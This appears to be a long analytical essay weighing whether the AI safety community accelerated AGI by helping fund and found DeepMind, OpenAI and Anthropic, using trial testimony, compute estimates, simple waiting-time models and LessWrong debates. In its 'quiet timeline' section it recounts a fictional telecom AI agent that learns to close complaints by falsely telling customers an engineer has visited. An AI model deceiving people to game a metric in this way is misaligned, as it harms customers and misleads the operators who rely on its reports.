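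China has a great deal of computing power, but its government has not concentrated it on one project. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that the country's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second) by the end of June 2026. According to the investor minutes, DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. If each does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is 20 exaflops, roughly 1% of the national total. A government running a crash programme to build AGI would presumably have given its most famous laboratory more.

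### Evidence that would change this judgement

Rivalry would explain early progress much better if a state had independently begun a large programme. Budget records might show, for example, that the Chinese government built the deep learning clusters promised in May 2016 and had researchers train ever larger language models on them. Papers from the Beijing Academy might show that it had planned a model of GPT-3's size before May 2020. Either discovery would mean that a state was already working towards large language models when OpenAI built them.

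Such a programme could have been secret, but chip sales limit how big it could have been. In 2016 the chips to train GPT-4 would have cost far more than Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so no government could have bought them unnoticed. GPT-3 needed about a sixtieth as much compute, so its chips would have cost around $50 million, or 6% of that revenue. An intelligence agency could have afforded this and perhaps concealed it. The agency would also have had to wait for the transformer in 2017, or buy several times as many chips to use an older design.

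## Which steps depended on a few people's choices?

Between about 2010 and 2022, somebody had to spend money on AGI before most investors and executives thought it sensible. Chips, academic research, company revenue and state rivalry don't explain this early spending. People with ties to the safety community put money into AGI when DeepMind first raised funds, when OpenAI started, when OpenAI made its language models a hundred times bigger, and when some of its staff left to found Anthropic.

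### DeepMind's first investor

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis didn't need the safety community to interest him in AI. His biographer, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis had been obsessed with AI since his teens and, before DeepMind, had run a company that tried to put it into computer games.

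Legg moved in the same circles as the community but disagreed with part of it. In a 2009 blog post quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he proposed a kind of venture capital company that would back several promising AGI teams. He was arguing against what he took to be the view of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), that only a single, centrally coordinated project could be safe. The institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known writer on AI doom.

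The founders did need the community to find an investor. They went to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran for people who expected machines to become smarter than humans. According to millicosm's *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to the technology investor Peter Thiel. In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) also credit Yudkowsky with the introduction and report that Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million at the time.

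Hassabis told the newspaper that he had prepared for a year for the meeting and planned to talk about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Someone that determined would probably have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky's help. But Thiel was a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute, so without the safety community there might have been neither the conference nor an investor who already took AGI seriously.

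Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, doubted that AI was dangerous until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at an airport restaurant in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). Yudkowsky's institute then introduced him to leading AI researchers, and he became an early backer and board member of DeepMind. Tallinn has since written that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company, so it is easy to exaggerate his part. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" about safety. This strategy works only if there is other money to displace, and there was very little in 2010.

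Hassabis has said that finding DeepMind's first funding was "very hard". An angel investor's blog post, Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), defends the investors who turned him down on the grounds that the company had no product or revenue. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that there was "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to invest in AI when a product was clearly more than a decade away. Hassabis himself expected to have "the field to ourselves for about four or five years", as Ahmed reports in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (2026). These accounts come mostly from Hassabis and his biographer, and a founder's story is more impressive if everyone else said no. The terms of the deal support them, though. Mallaby says Thiel got half the company, and a founder with other offers would be unlikely to sell half for $2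 million.

The shortage of money lasted two or three years. By the end of 2012, according to Metz and colleagues, Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind, and Google bought it in early 2014 for about $650 million. The LessWrong post *Book review*, also on Mallaby's biography, reports that Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. If Thiel had refused in 2010, Hassabis could probably have raised money in 2012 or 2013, unless he had already taken a job at Google or Facebook. DeepMind's founding would therefore have been hard to replace within two years, but not within three or four.

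### Fear of Google and the founding of OpenAI

DeepMind may have affected the race most through Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX. In about 2012 Hassabis warned him that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Musk had not thought of that, according to Metz and colleagues, and he soon invested in DeepMind. He later tried to buy the company but lost it to Google.

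In July 2015 Musk quarrelled about AI with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, at a birthday party. A few weeks later he had dinner with Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up incubator, and several researchers, and they launched OpenAI that December. In between, Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board. Hassabis came to believe that Musk and another guest, the investor Reid Hoffman, had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them against it, according to a passage from Mallaby's book in *Book review*.

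The safety community supplied some of the ideas behind OpenAI. In 2014 and 2015, Musk and Altman each publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He may have meant this partly as a taunt, since Yudkowsky considers OpenAI's launch a disaster, but the claim fits what the founders said at the time.

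Much of the detailed evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk accused them of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he testified, meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony* reports that he wanted to create the opposite of Google, which to him meant an open-source nonprofit. He also said he had come up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people and provided all the initial funding, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*.

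All the main witnesses had something to gain. Musk ran a competitor, xAI, and was seeking up to $150 billion in damages. Musk's lawyer put Brockman's stake in OpenAI at about $30 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, valued his own stake at around $7 billion, CTech reports. A week before the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) noted that neither side had produced a decisive document. The jury decided on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whose history is right.

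Both sides did describe a fear of Google. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Brockman, testifying against him, said Musk left in 2018 because he thought OpenAI could not compete with Google. Both sides also agreed that Musk's money was important. He gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026). He admitted in court that his earlier claim of $100 million was mistaken.

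Musk and Brockman disagreed about who had recruited Sutskever from Google. Musk said he had, and that Page never spoke to him again. Brockman said that he and Altman courted ten candidates, including Sutskever, at a retreat in Napa in 2015. The best evidence is a text message from that November, in which Sutskever worried that the work would become "very stressful" with Musk "bankrolling" it. Musk's money was evidently part of the offer, but his involvement may have made Sutskever harder to recruit. Brockman said that Musk attracted some candidates and put off others.

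Sutskever's move matters because it is harder to guess what he would have done without OpenAI than what the other founders would have done. According to Mallaby, DeepMind tried hard to keep him at Google. If he had stayed, he would have been there when his colleagues published the transformer 18 months later, and he might have persuaded the company to train much bigger models. OpenAI's founding may therefore have delayed work at Google while speeding it up elsewhere.

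### Open Philanthropy's grant and Musk's exit

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI money only after the company was running. In March 2017 it awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years, nearly as much as Musk gave in total. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, not from the money. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to help shape the company's approach to safety and governance. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers.

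This reasoning assumed that OpenAI would be important with or without the grant. But Musk stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million that May, and Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was half of what he had been giving. So the money was more useful to OpenAI than Open Philanthropy could have known in March. It was probably still not essential, because OpenAI had other rich supporters. Altman testified that he had given more than $20 million himself.

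OpenAI's founders, including Musk, had by then decided they needed a for-profit company to attract talent and raise enough money. Musk wanted to control it and the others refused, as Ruwitch reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk left in February 2018, intending to build AGI at Tesla. Brockman recalled him saying that the most important thing was catching up and that he would not work on safety. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee with more than $50 million in the company, testified that Musk seemed to want to build AGI very fast because he feared what others would do with it. If these witnesses are right, Musk fits Habryka's suspicion that worrying about AGI makes people race to build it.

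Musk's next five years are also a rough test of whether money and fear were enough to produce a second OpenAI. He had plenty of both, and Tesla had engineers and computers. But Tesla produced no rival to GPT-3, and Musk didn't start xAI until 2023, after ChatGPT came out. He was busy with cars and rockets, but most other billionaires would also have had other commitments.

An email shown at the trial gives one reason to think that substitutes were closer than they look. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model of roughly GPT-3's ability that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does" (quoted in Willison 2026). Stability AI was a start-up that gave its models away. Altman added that such a release "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". If OpenAI had been discouraging competitors for years, it is the reason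 some substitutes never appeared. But the email is from 2022, and there is no sign that OpenAI worried about this in 2018.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

A commenter on the LessWrong post *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities* accepts that Yudkowsky may have helped inspire OpenAI but doubts that OpenAI's work was pivotal for AI capabilities. The best case for calling it pivotal is GPT-3. OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 came 15 months later with almost the same design but 175 billion parameters.

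The community contributed more directly to GPT-3 than to OpenAI's founding. Amodei, who had ties to effective altruism, led the work on GPT-3, according to Metz and colleagues. Most of the money came from outside the community. According to KTVU's record, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, testified that his company had worried about Google's advances in AI and chips. He said that when he visited OpenAI, he saw a robot that could solve a Rubik's cube but nothing that fitted Microsoft's commercial interests. Microsoft invested anyway, he said, without expecting a profit. Microsoft was a defendant in the case, so he had reason to play down its commercial motives.

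Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that the other laboratories could have done what OpenAI did but lacked the conviction. In his view, Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on such a speculative idea, and DeepMind thought that AGI would require researchers to discover many separate algorithms. OpenAI had less money than either, but it had bet that simple networks would keep getting more capable as they grew.

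Later evidence supports much of this. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as saying that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". Its author thinks DeepMind fell behind for a while because it underestimated scaling in about 2019. Even some of OpenAI's allies had doubts. In 2022, two years after GPT-3, Bill Gates told Altman and Brockman that he doubted large language models could work. He set them a challenge, and that August GPT-4 got 59 of 60 questions right on an advanced biology exam.

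But Branwen was writing from outside the companies, and their published models show that they were not standing still.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

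Nvidia, Microsoft and Google did not need to believe in Branwen's scaling hypothesis to make their next models a few times bigger than their last. Nvidia sells the chips for training large models, and Microsoft rents out computers full of them, so both could use a record-breaking model as advertising, a motive unrelated to AGI. Google wanted a single model that could translate, summarize and answer questions.

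OpenAI estimated that training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations, about 9.5 times as many as Google's largest T5 model. By a rough calculation, if Google had increased its training compute fivefold every year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020, it would have reached GPT-3's level 1.4 years after T5 (log 9.5 ÷ log 5). That would have been in about March 2021, ten months after OpenAI. But OpenAI's success probably raised that growth rate. With threefold annual growth, the delay would have been about 18 months, and with doubling every year, more than two and a half years.

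The calculation covers only the size of the training run. GPT-3 surprised people because it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Google had trained T5 mainly to fill in missing words, then adjusted it for particular tasks, so a larger T5 might not have shown the same ability so clearly. Somebody would also have had to offer the model to the public. Still, several companies had done training runs within a factor of about ten of GPT-3's, and DeepMind was already enlarging its own models. A model like GPT-3 would probably have existed within a year or two if OpenAI had stopped after GPT-2.

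### Anthropic as another competitor

Amodei and some colleagues disliked the commercial direction that OpenAI took with Microsoft's money. They asked the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic. Metz and colleagues write that the group planned to build AI with the tight controls that effective altruists wanted.

Anthropic depended on the safety community for money as well as people. Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving, and led a $124 million investment round. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud. Ordinary investors might have backed a team that had just built GPT-3, but before ChatGPT they probably wouldn't have given so much to a company that wasn't in a hurry to sell anything.

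Tallinn saw the danger when he invested in Anthropic. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation". Anthropic seems to have had little effect on competition until ChatGPT came out. Tallinn said Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but held it back to deal with safety concerns. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI, and the loss of their skills may have slowed OpenAI down.

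Anthropic may still have affected the race. According to *Book review*, OpenAI released ChatGPT somewhat hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. If so, Anthropic brought forward the launch that alarmed Google without launching anything itself. The claim is third-hand, from a review of a biography of a competitor. The rumour also could hardly have changed the date by more than a few months, since OpenAI already had the model.

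Anthropic has had a larger effect since 2023. That year Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion and Google $2 billion, giving two of the richest companies a stake in another frontier lab's success. Anthropic started far behind OpenAI and DeepMind and has caught up with or arguably overtaken them. Some of this progress would have happened at OpenAI if Anthropic's founders had stayed there, but the other labs would not have faced the pressure that Anthropic puts on them.

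A fourth or fifth American competitor was very likely by 2024, because after ChatGPT investors were eager to fund anyone with experience of large models. Musk started xAI in 2023, and other OpenAI leaders, including Sutskever, have since founded companies. It is less certain that one of these competitors would have been good enough to apply similar pressure, because most newcomers never reached the frontier.

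### A small share of the work or a large one?

In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, commenters argued about how to measure the community's share of AI progress. One thought new safety researchers would speed up AI less than earlier ones had, because AGI was now "in the water supply" and companies no longer needed anyone to suggest it. Another replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had produced a huge part of the past decade's progress and that both were closely tied to safety researchers.

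The first commenter answered that both things could be true. Most machine learning researchers used to ignore AGI, so the safety community did a fairly small share of all capabilities work but a considerably larger share of the work by people who took AGI seriously. The commenter gave this as the reason the community helped create the labs.

Suppose, for illustration, that there were 10,000 AI researchers in 2015, of whom 200 took AGI seriously, and that 100 of those 200 had come to AGI through the safety community. Removing those 100 would take away 1% of all researchers but half of those who might start an AGI lab. The loss would hardly matter if progress depends on the total amount of research, but it would be serious if progress depends on somebody betting on AGI early. The second possibility resembles the case in Price's model where half of the people searching for an idea disappear.

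Others in the discussion thought this still gave the community too little credit or blame. One argued that founding a lab is capabilities work, so the community's share of the total was large. Another objected to counting people by whether they believed in AGI. Many researchers, they said, now talk about AGI because it has become respectable, but a few worked out for themselves what would come next and made the plan others followed. On this view, Anthropic caught up partly because its staff took seriously ideas that most researchers at rival labs still found embarrassing, such as AI that improves itself.

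A defender can point to several researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun worked on neural networks for decades when few people cared, long before there was a safety community. Hassabis was set on AI as a teenager, and Sutskever was one of the best young researchers in the field before he joined OpenAI. Fear of the consequences would not have stopped all of them either. According to *Book review*, Bostrom once asked Hinton why he continued his research if he expected governments to use it to terrorize people, and Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

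The reply is convincing about the research but less so about the spending. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun spent most of their careers at universities or in ordinary corporate research, and none of them set out to spend millions of dollars on one language model in 2019. Hassabis cared about AGI as much as anyone and had Google's money, but he thought OpenAI's method was brute force. Of the people on the list, only Sutskever clearly believed in scale and had a chance to act on it, and he did so at a lab that Musk had funded out of fear of AGI.

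How much of this list the community looks responsible for also depends on who counts as a member. Legg wrote about AGI before DeepMind existed and found the company's first investor at Yudkowsky's conference, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky's institute about how to make AGI safe. Musk took the community's warnings seriously but hardly belonged to it. If both men count as members, the community looks responsible for DeepMind and OpenAI, but if neither does, it contributed an introduction, a grant and some of the staff. Membership is a poor guide to responsibility here, because the charge is about influence, and people can act on an idea without joining the group that spread it.

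### Substitutes for each step

The table gives a judgement on each step, taking the earlier steps as they happened.

| Step | Would a substitute have come within a year or two? | Strength of the evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First funding of DeepMind, 2010 | Probably not, but by 2013 money was available | Good on the shortage of investors, though mostly from Hassabis's side | Whether Hassabis would have waited |
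| Founding of OpenAI, 2015 | Not for a well-funded, independent AGI lab | Good on Musk's money and the fear of Google, poor on who recruited whom | What Sutskever would have done at Google |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Probably, for a model of similar size | Fairly good, because rivals published their models | Whether anyone would have noticed and sold its abilities as quickly |
| Founding of Anthropic, 2021 | Yes for another competitor by about 2024, no for one with the same purpose | Good on the founders and money, weak on the ChatGPT rumour | How much faster rivals have moved because of it |

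Earlier steps led to later ones. Hassabis alarmed Musk, Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed him more, and he funded OpenAI. OpenAI then trained the people who founded Anthropic. If Thiel had declined to fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic might never have existed in any recognizable form.

The substitutes for GPT-3 also drew on OpenAI's earlier work. Nvidia built Megatron-LM on GPT-2's design, so it is evidence only of what would have happened without GPT-3. Google's T5 is better evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI, because it came from a line of Google models that began with the transformer, although those models had also borrowed from OpenAI's first GPT. Replacing the steps one at a time therefore leaves most of the community's influence in place.

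## How much later would the same capabilities have come?

Habryka's accusation was about timelines, so how much later a rival would have reached the same capabilities matters more than whether a rival existed. "Someone else would have done it" is true whether the rival was ten weeks or ten years behind. The delay depends on how many other teams were trying, how likely each was to succeed, how many would have existed without the accused labs, and how fast chips were getting cheaper.

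### A model of the wait

The model here is an illustration with made-up rates. Suppose chips become cheap enough for some result, such as a language model as good as GPT-3, and n independent teams try to achieve it. Each succeeds at a rate of r per year. (A rate of 0.1 means slightly less than a 10% chance in any one year.) The average wait until the first success is 1/(nr) years. With one team fewer it is 1/((n − 1)r), so removing a team adds

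1/((n − 1)r) − 1/(nr) = 1/(n(n − 1)r)

The table uses r = 0.1.

| Teams | Average wait | Delay from removing one team at random | Delay if that team would have come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 5 | 2 years | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 6 weeks | 13 months |

The average delay from removing a random team shrinks roughly with the square of the number of teams, which helps the defense. But that average is low partly because a random team usually would not have come first, and removing it then causes no delay. OpenAI did come first with GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The delay from removing a known winner is the time the other teams would still have needed, 1/((n − 1)r), where n is the number of teams and r is each team's rate of success. This is n times the delay for a random team. If a defender counts five teams and uses the random-team formula to estimate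 that OpenAI brought these capabilities forward by six months, the correct estimate is two and a half years.

Rethink Priorities estimated a 6-month wait without OpenAI's papers, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months, which gives a rough idea of realistic rates. In the model, an average wait of six months means a 5% chance of waiting more than 18 months, which matches the top of that range. The other teams' combined rate is then 2 per year, or about a third per year each if six teams (say DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and the Beijing Academy) shared it equally.

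### Teams that exist because of other teams

The formula fails if the teams aren't independent. Suppose again that there are five teams with r = 0.1, but three of them exist only because of the oldest. Perhaps its former employees founded one, and two rich companies started the others because they feared it. Removing the oldest team then leaves only one, and the average wait rises from 2 years to 10. The delay is eight years instead of six months, though an outsider would count five teams in both cases.

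Teams may also be similar because they share a cause, such as the transformer paper. This is less of a problem for the defense, because Google would still have published that paper if OpenAI had never existed. The delay is longer when the remaining teams depended on the people we imagine removing.

The charge concerns a world without any of the three labs, which excludes DeepMind, one of the six on the list, as well as OpenAI. Nvidia based its 2019 model on GPT-2, and the Beijing Academy unveiled its models after GPT-3, so perhaps neither would have tried without OpenAI's example. If so, only Google, Microsoft and Meta remain, and the average wait is one year at the same rates. If Microsoft and Meta also needed an example to follow, only Google remains, and the average wait is three years, until about May 2023.

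OpenAI took another two and a half years to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. At that pace, an equivalent of ChatGPT would have appeared in late 2023 with three independent teams, and in late 2025 with Google alone. The claim that equally capable models would have existed by about 2024 is therefore true with three teams but not with Google alone. Google had already demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021, so a three-year delay is probably too long an estimate for the model itself, though it may be reasonable for a public release.

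A defender who lists four supposed causes of AI progress has named only two sources of teams that could have replaced the accused labs, company money and state rivalry. The other two causes, cheap chips and academic research, determine when a result becomes possible and raise every team's chances. Company money and state rivalry also depended partly on the accused labs, since ChatGPT set off much of the spending and AlphaGo some of the rivalry. After 2022 that spending also paid for more chips. The influence ran the other way too, as Google's money kept DeepMind going after 2014. Dependence on the labs hardly matters for the breakthrough of 2012, but it matters more for the language models and most for the race that followed.

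*OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* argues that progress depended strongly on these particular labs. It argues that new labs would not automatically replace them, because their founders believed in AGI when the subject was taboo among researchers and worked on it despite financial incentives to do otherwise. This is convincing about 2010 but much less so about the years since ChatGPT, when believing in AGI has helped founders raise money.

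### When the chances rise every year

So far r has stayed constant, but an experiment that only Google can afford this year may be cheap for a start-up in six years. Suppose instead that each team's rate starts at r and doubles every two years. The chip prices discussed earlier imply a doubling time of 1.7 to 2.6 years for computing power per dollar, so two years is a reasonable choice if chances rise in line with it. The median wait, by which a success is as likely as not, is then

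t = 2 log₂(1 + (ln 2)² / (2nr))

With r = 0.1, the median delay is 1.1 years with five teams and 3.5 years with one. At a constant rate, the medians would be 1.4 and 6.9 years, so the gap between five teams and one would be about 5.5 years instead of 2.4.

In this model, losing four teams out of five can't delay the median by more than about 4.6 years, however small r is. That is how long one team needs (log₂ 5 doublings) to reach the rate that five teams started with. If the rate were constant instead, the delay would have no upper limit as r got smaller.

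This helps the defense a lot if a lack of money is what holds the other teams back. Cheaper chips would have let more teams without Google's doubts compete, though they wouldn't have removed the doubts that held Google back.

### The catch-up reply

The best-known reply to Habryka relies on the same mechanism. In a comment on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a reader recalled the impression that Habryka's "quite large" effect on timelines meant more than a decade, and doubted that the effect could be that large. The reader accepted that the labs had more vision than ordinary companies, and that this made it respectable to spend millions of dollars on training general models, but thought their vision had mostly changed when AGI research started, and the end date much less.

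Gamers would still have bought graphics cards without the labs, so the reader thought that a card much like the best one of 2023 would have existed, probably with fewer circuits specialised for neural networks. As performance per dollar rose, more people could have tried scaling up neural networks, until one of them convinced investors. The reader had done fringe AI projects for fun before moving into safety research, and expected that they and many others would have noticed the opportunity.

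Progress would then have been faster than in our world because of a hardware overhang, a stock of cheap computing power that AI developers had not yet used. The reader guessed that even if the community had given our world a ten-year head start, the other world would have reached AGI less than four years after ours. This would not hold if much of the progress had come from ideas that researchers could only find one after another, because more hardware would not let a latecomer skip them. The reader thought AI had advanced more by people trying things until the hardware was good enough for one of them to work.

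Compute growth rates allow a rough check. Suppose a latecomer starts ten years after OpenAI with GPT-3's budget, then increases training compute fivefold a year, as the real developers did. If chips improve by 30% to 49% a year, the latecomer's first model gets 14 to 54 times as much compute as GPT-3. The real developers needed only 1.6 to 2.5 years to grow by that factor, so the ten-year delay shrinks to about eight years, twice the reader's limit.

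To finish the sprint within four years of our world, the latecomer would need cheap chips and either much faster spending growth than the real companies had or a decade of better algorithms. Both are plausible. At these rates, the $12 million of compute in GPT-3's final training run would cost $0.2 to $0.9 million in 2030. An investor who saw good results at that price might multiply the budget by a hundred in one step. But data centres and chip factories take years to build, so extra money can speed up the early part of the sprint more than the end.

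Other participants in the thread gave guesses without calculations. One put the speed-up at around five years in expectation and was "very angry" about it. Another was surprised that people thought it was so short, having assumed they would say 10 to 40 years. Someone replied that unless hardware progress stopped, computing would have become so cheap that somebody would have tried the same things within a decade.

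The most careful answer partly contradicted both sides. Its writer did not think that AGI arriving soon was "particularly overdetermined" and thought the details could matter quite a bit, but gave only about a 3% chance that people close to the rationality community had sped it up by more than a decade. This amounts to accepting the "eventually" version of premise 1 and doubting the "about the same date" version. A defense that relies on the dates being about the same would fail even if the guess of five years, far from the highest, were right.

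These guesses are about AGI, while the historical evidence is about particular models and products. A commenter elsewhere on LessWrong guessed that in nine months Anthropic's existence had led to two significant product features and brought AGI three to five months closer. A participant in a debate about AI companies called it "a big leap" to assume that releasing a product some months early brings transformative AI forward by the same amount. That objection is sound, because if factories or electricity limit the last stage, a chatbot released a year early may bring AGI forward by much less than a year. The further away AGI is, the more such limits there may be, and *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* advises people to prepare for AGI in 20 or 50 years as well as in the next ten.

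### Would the chips have been there?

The catch-up reply assumes that chips would have improved at about the same rate without the labs. In a LessWrong debate about pausing AI development, one participant argued that chip progress depends on demand from AGI labs, and thought it "kind of crazy" to suppose that Nvidia ignores expected sales when it plans. The participant also took Nvidia's shortage of chips during a boom as a sign that it invests cautiously and would invest less if its largest customers stopped buying.

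An opponent replied that we had the hardware because of video games. The shortage could have come from physical limits on how fast factories can expand, and from Nvidia's near-monopoly, since a monopolist profits by producing less. The opponent also expected people to keep buying chips to run existing models even if nobody trained new ones. That last point makes sense for a pause in training, but it doesn't apply to a world where nobody has built a popular model yet.

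Epoch AI's price data support the opponent's view on chip quality. Performance per dollar rose about tenfold between Nvidia's P100 in 2016 and its A100 in 2020, before the boom, and less than fourfold between the A100 and the recent GB300. The second figure understates technical progress, because Nvidia could charge more during a shortage. The A100 owed part of its advantage to circuits for neural network arithmetic, which gamers alone might not have paid for. But Google had designed its own AI chips for speech recognition, so at least some of the demand for such circuits had nothing to do with AGI.

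The objection is stronger when applied to the quantity of chips. Chip sales surged after ChatGPT, and Nvidia now earns about 93% of its revenue from data centres. Without the boom, a latecomer would find good chips at low prices, but not many of them, and would have to wait for factories to expand. The overhang would therefore be smaller than the catch-up reply suggests.

In the model, slower chip progress lengthens the delay by a few years at most. If the doubling time is two years in the five-team world but four in the one-team world, the gap between the median waits grows from 2.4 years to 3.4. If chip progress stops completely in the one-team world, the gap is 5.8 years.

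### The quiet timeline

In October 2025, LessWrong user Davidmanheim turned the catch-up idea into a year-by-year story, *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*. It describes a world where Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and where DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. In that world, nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction.

AlexNet still happens in this world, and the transformer still comes from work on translation. The first very large language models appear in 2021 as an obscure cloud service, with abilities between those of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Businesses use them to negotiate prices and answer customers, but nobody makes them much bigger until hobbyists show that it is worthwhile. The models reach the level of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's original model, in 2025 and the size of GPT-4 in 2026, each about three years later than in reality. Large companies then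 quietly invest billions of dollars. By 2028 the imagined world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, after a slower rise and "a far more explosive ending".

Safety gets much less attention in this alternative history. Vendors leave guardrails to their customers. When a telecom company's AI agent learns to close complaints by telling people that an engineer has already visited, the industry improves its dashboards but otherwise continues as before. By the time anyone worries about losing control of AI, it runs much of the economy. Davidmanheim accepts that the real labs accelerated progress, but concludes that without them people would not have had more time to solve safety problems, because nobody would have raised them.

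This probably overstates how careless ordinary companies are, since Google held back its chatbots partly because of its own safety principles. But those principles dealt with offensive or false answers, and a company can take them seriously without ever asking whether its models might escape control.

If AI progress starts later and then moves faster, researchers also have less time to study the kind of system that becomes AGI. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion used made-up numbers to illustrate the choice between ten years of safety work with access to that kind of system only in the last two, and six years with access throughout. Which is better depends on more than when AGI arrives.

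### Groundwater and founders

Under the essay, a commenter guessed that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone like them would look much more like ours, perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025. The commenter argued that ideas about thinking machines were already "in the groundwater". Philosophy students read about the Turing test, the chess computer Deep Blue was a major cultural event, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were predicting when computers would overtake people. Engineers with better neural networks would therefore still have thought of beating humans at Go or building better chatbots. They thought Yudkowsky's introductions between founders and investors slightly sped up a process already under way.

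Davidmanheim replied that people who argue like this assume technology is predetermined, and asked whether Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field with the goals they actually had. The reply gave solar power in the 1970s and 1980s as an example of a technology that sat unused because nobody was excited about it. Davidmanheim also thought the commenter was ignoring founder effects, the lasting influence of the people who start an organisation, since the companies that began with a concern for safety still differ greatly from those that did not.

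The commenter's estimate of a six-to-twelve-month delay is for a world without a few writers, while the essay's estimate of about three years is for a world that also lacks three companies. Both could be right, because the companies might have existed without the writers. Hassabis wanted to build AI long before he met Yudkowsky, so a world without Yudkowsky might still have had DeepMind, or something like it a few years later.

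The evidence is mixed on the point they did dispute. Google's reluctance to scale up or release its models supports Davidmanheim's position. Solar power is a weaker comparison, because it had to compete with cheap fossil fuels, while companies had profitable uses for language models from the start. Another commenter suggested that Replika, an AI companion app, might have rediscovered large models. Its users would have wanted companions that could also write essays or check homework, and each request would have been a reason to build a bigger model.

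### Imagined histories as a check

None of this is evidence about what would have happened, as Davidmanheim says of the essay. A writer can make an imagined history end in any year, and the same premises would also fit a history where nobody tries scaling until 2032. Detail makes a story more persuasive but less likely to be true, because each added event might not have happened.

But the writer of a detailed story has to decide who pays for the models and which chips they use, and a reader can check those decisions against real figures. In the essay, a model as big as GPT-4 costs several million dollars in 2026, compared with $100 million or more in reality. At the rates measured by Epoch AI, four years of cheaper chips would only cut $100 million to between $20 million and $35 million. Better algorithms would have to account for the rest of the drop, in a world with fewer people looking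 for them.

The sudden burst of spending in 2027 would also require a huge supply of chips that nobody had planned for. Davidmanheim explains the supply by inventing a deal in which ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other firms during the pandemic. One commenter noticed that the story might need more than one departure from real history. The absence of the safety community doesn't explain why ASML would give up its monopoly. Without that deal, the latecomers would have to wait for more machines and factories, and AGI would arrive later than in the essay.

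## If it would have happened anyway, is anyone to blame?

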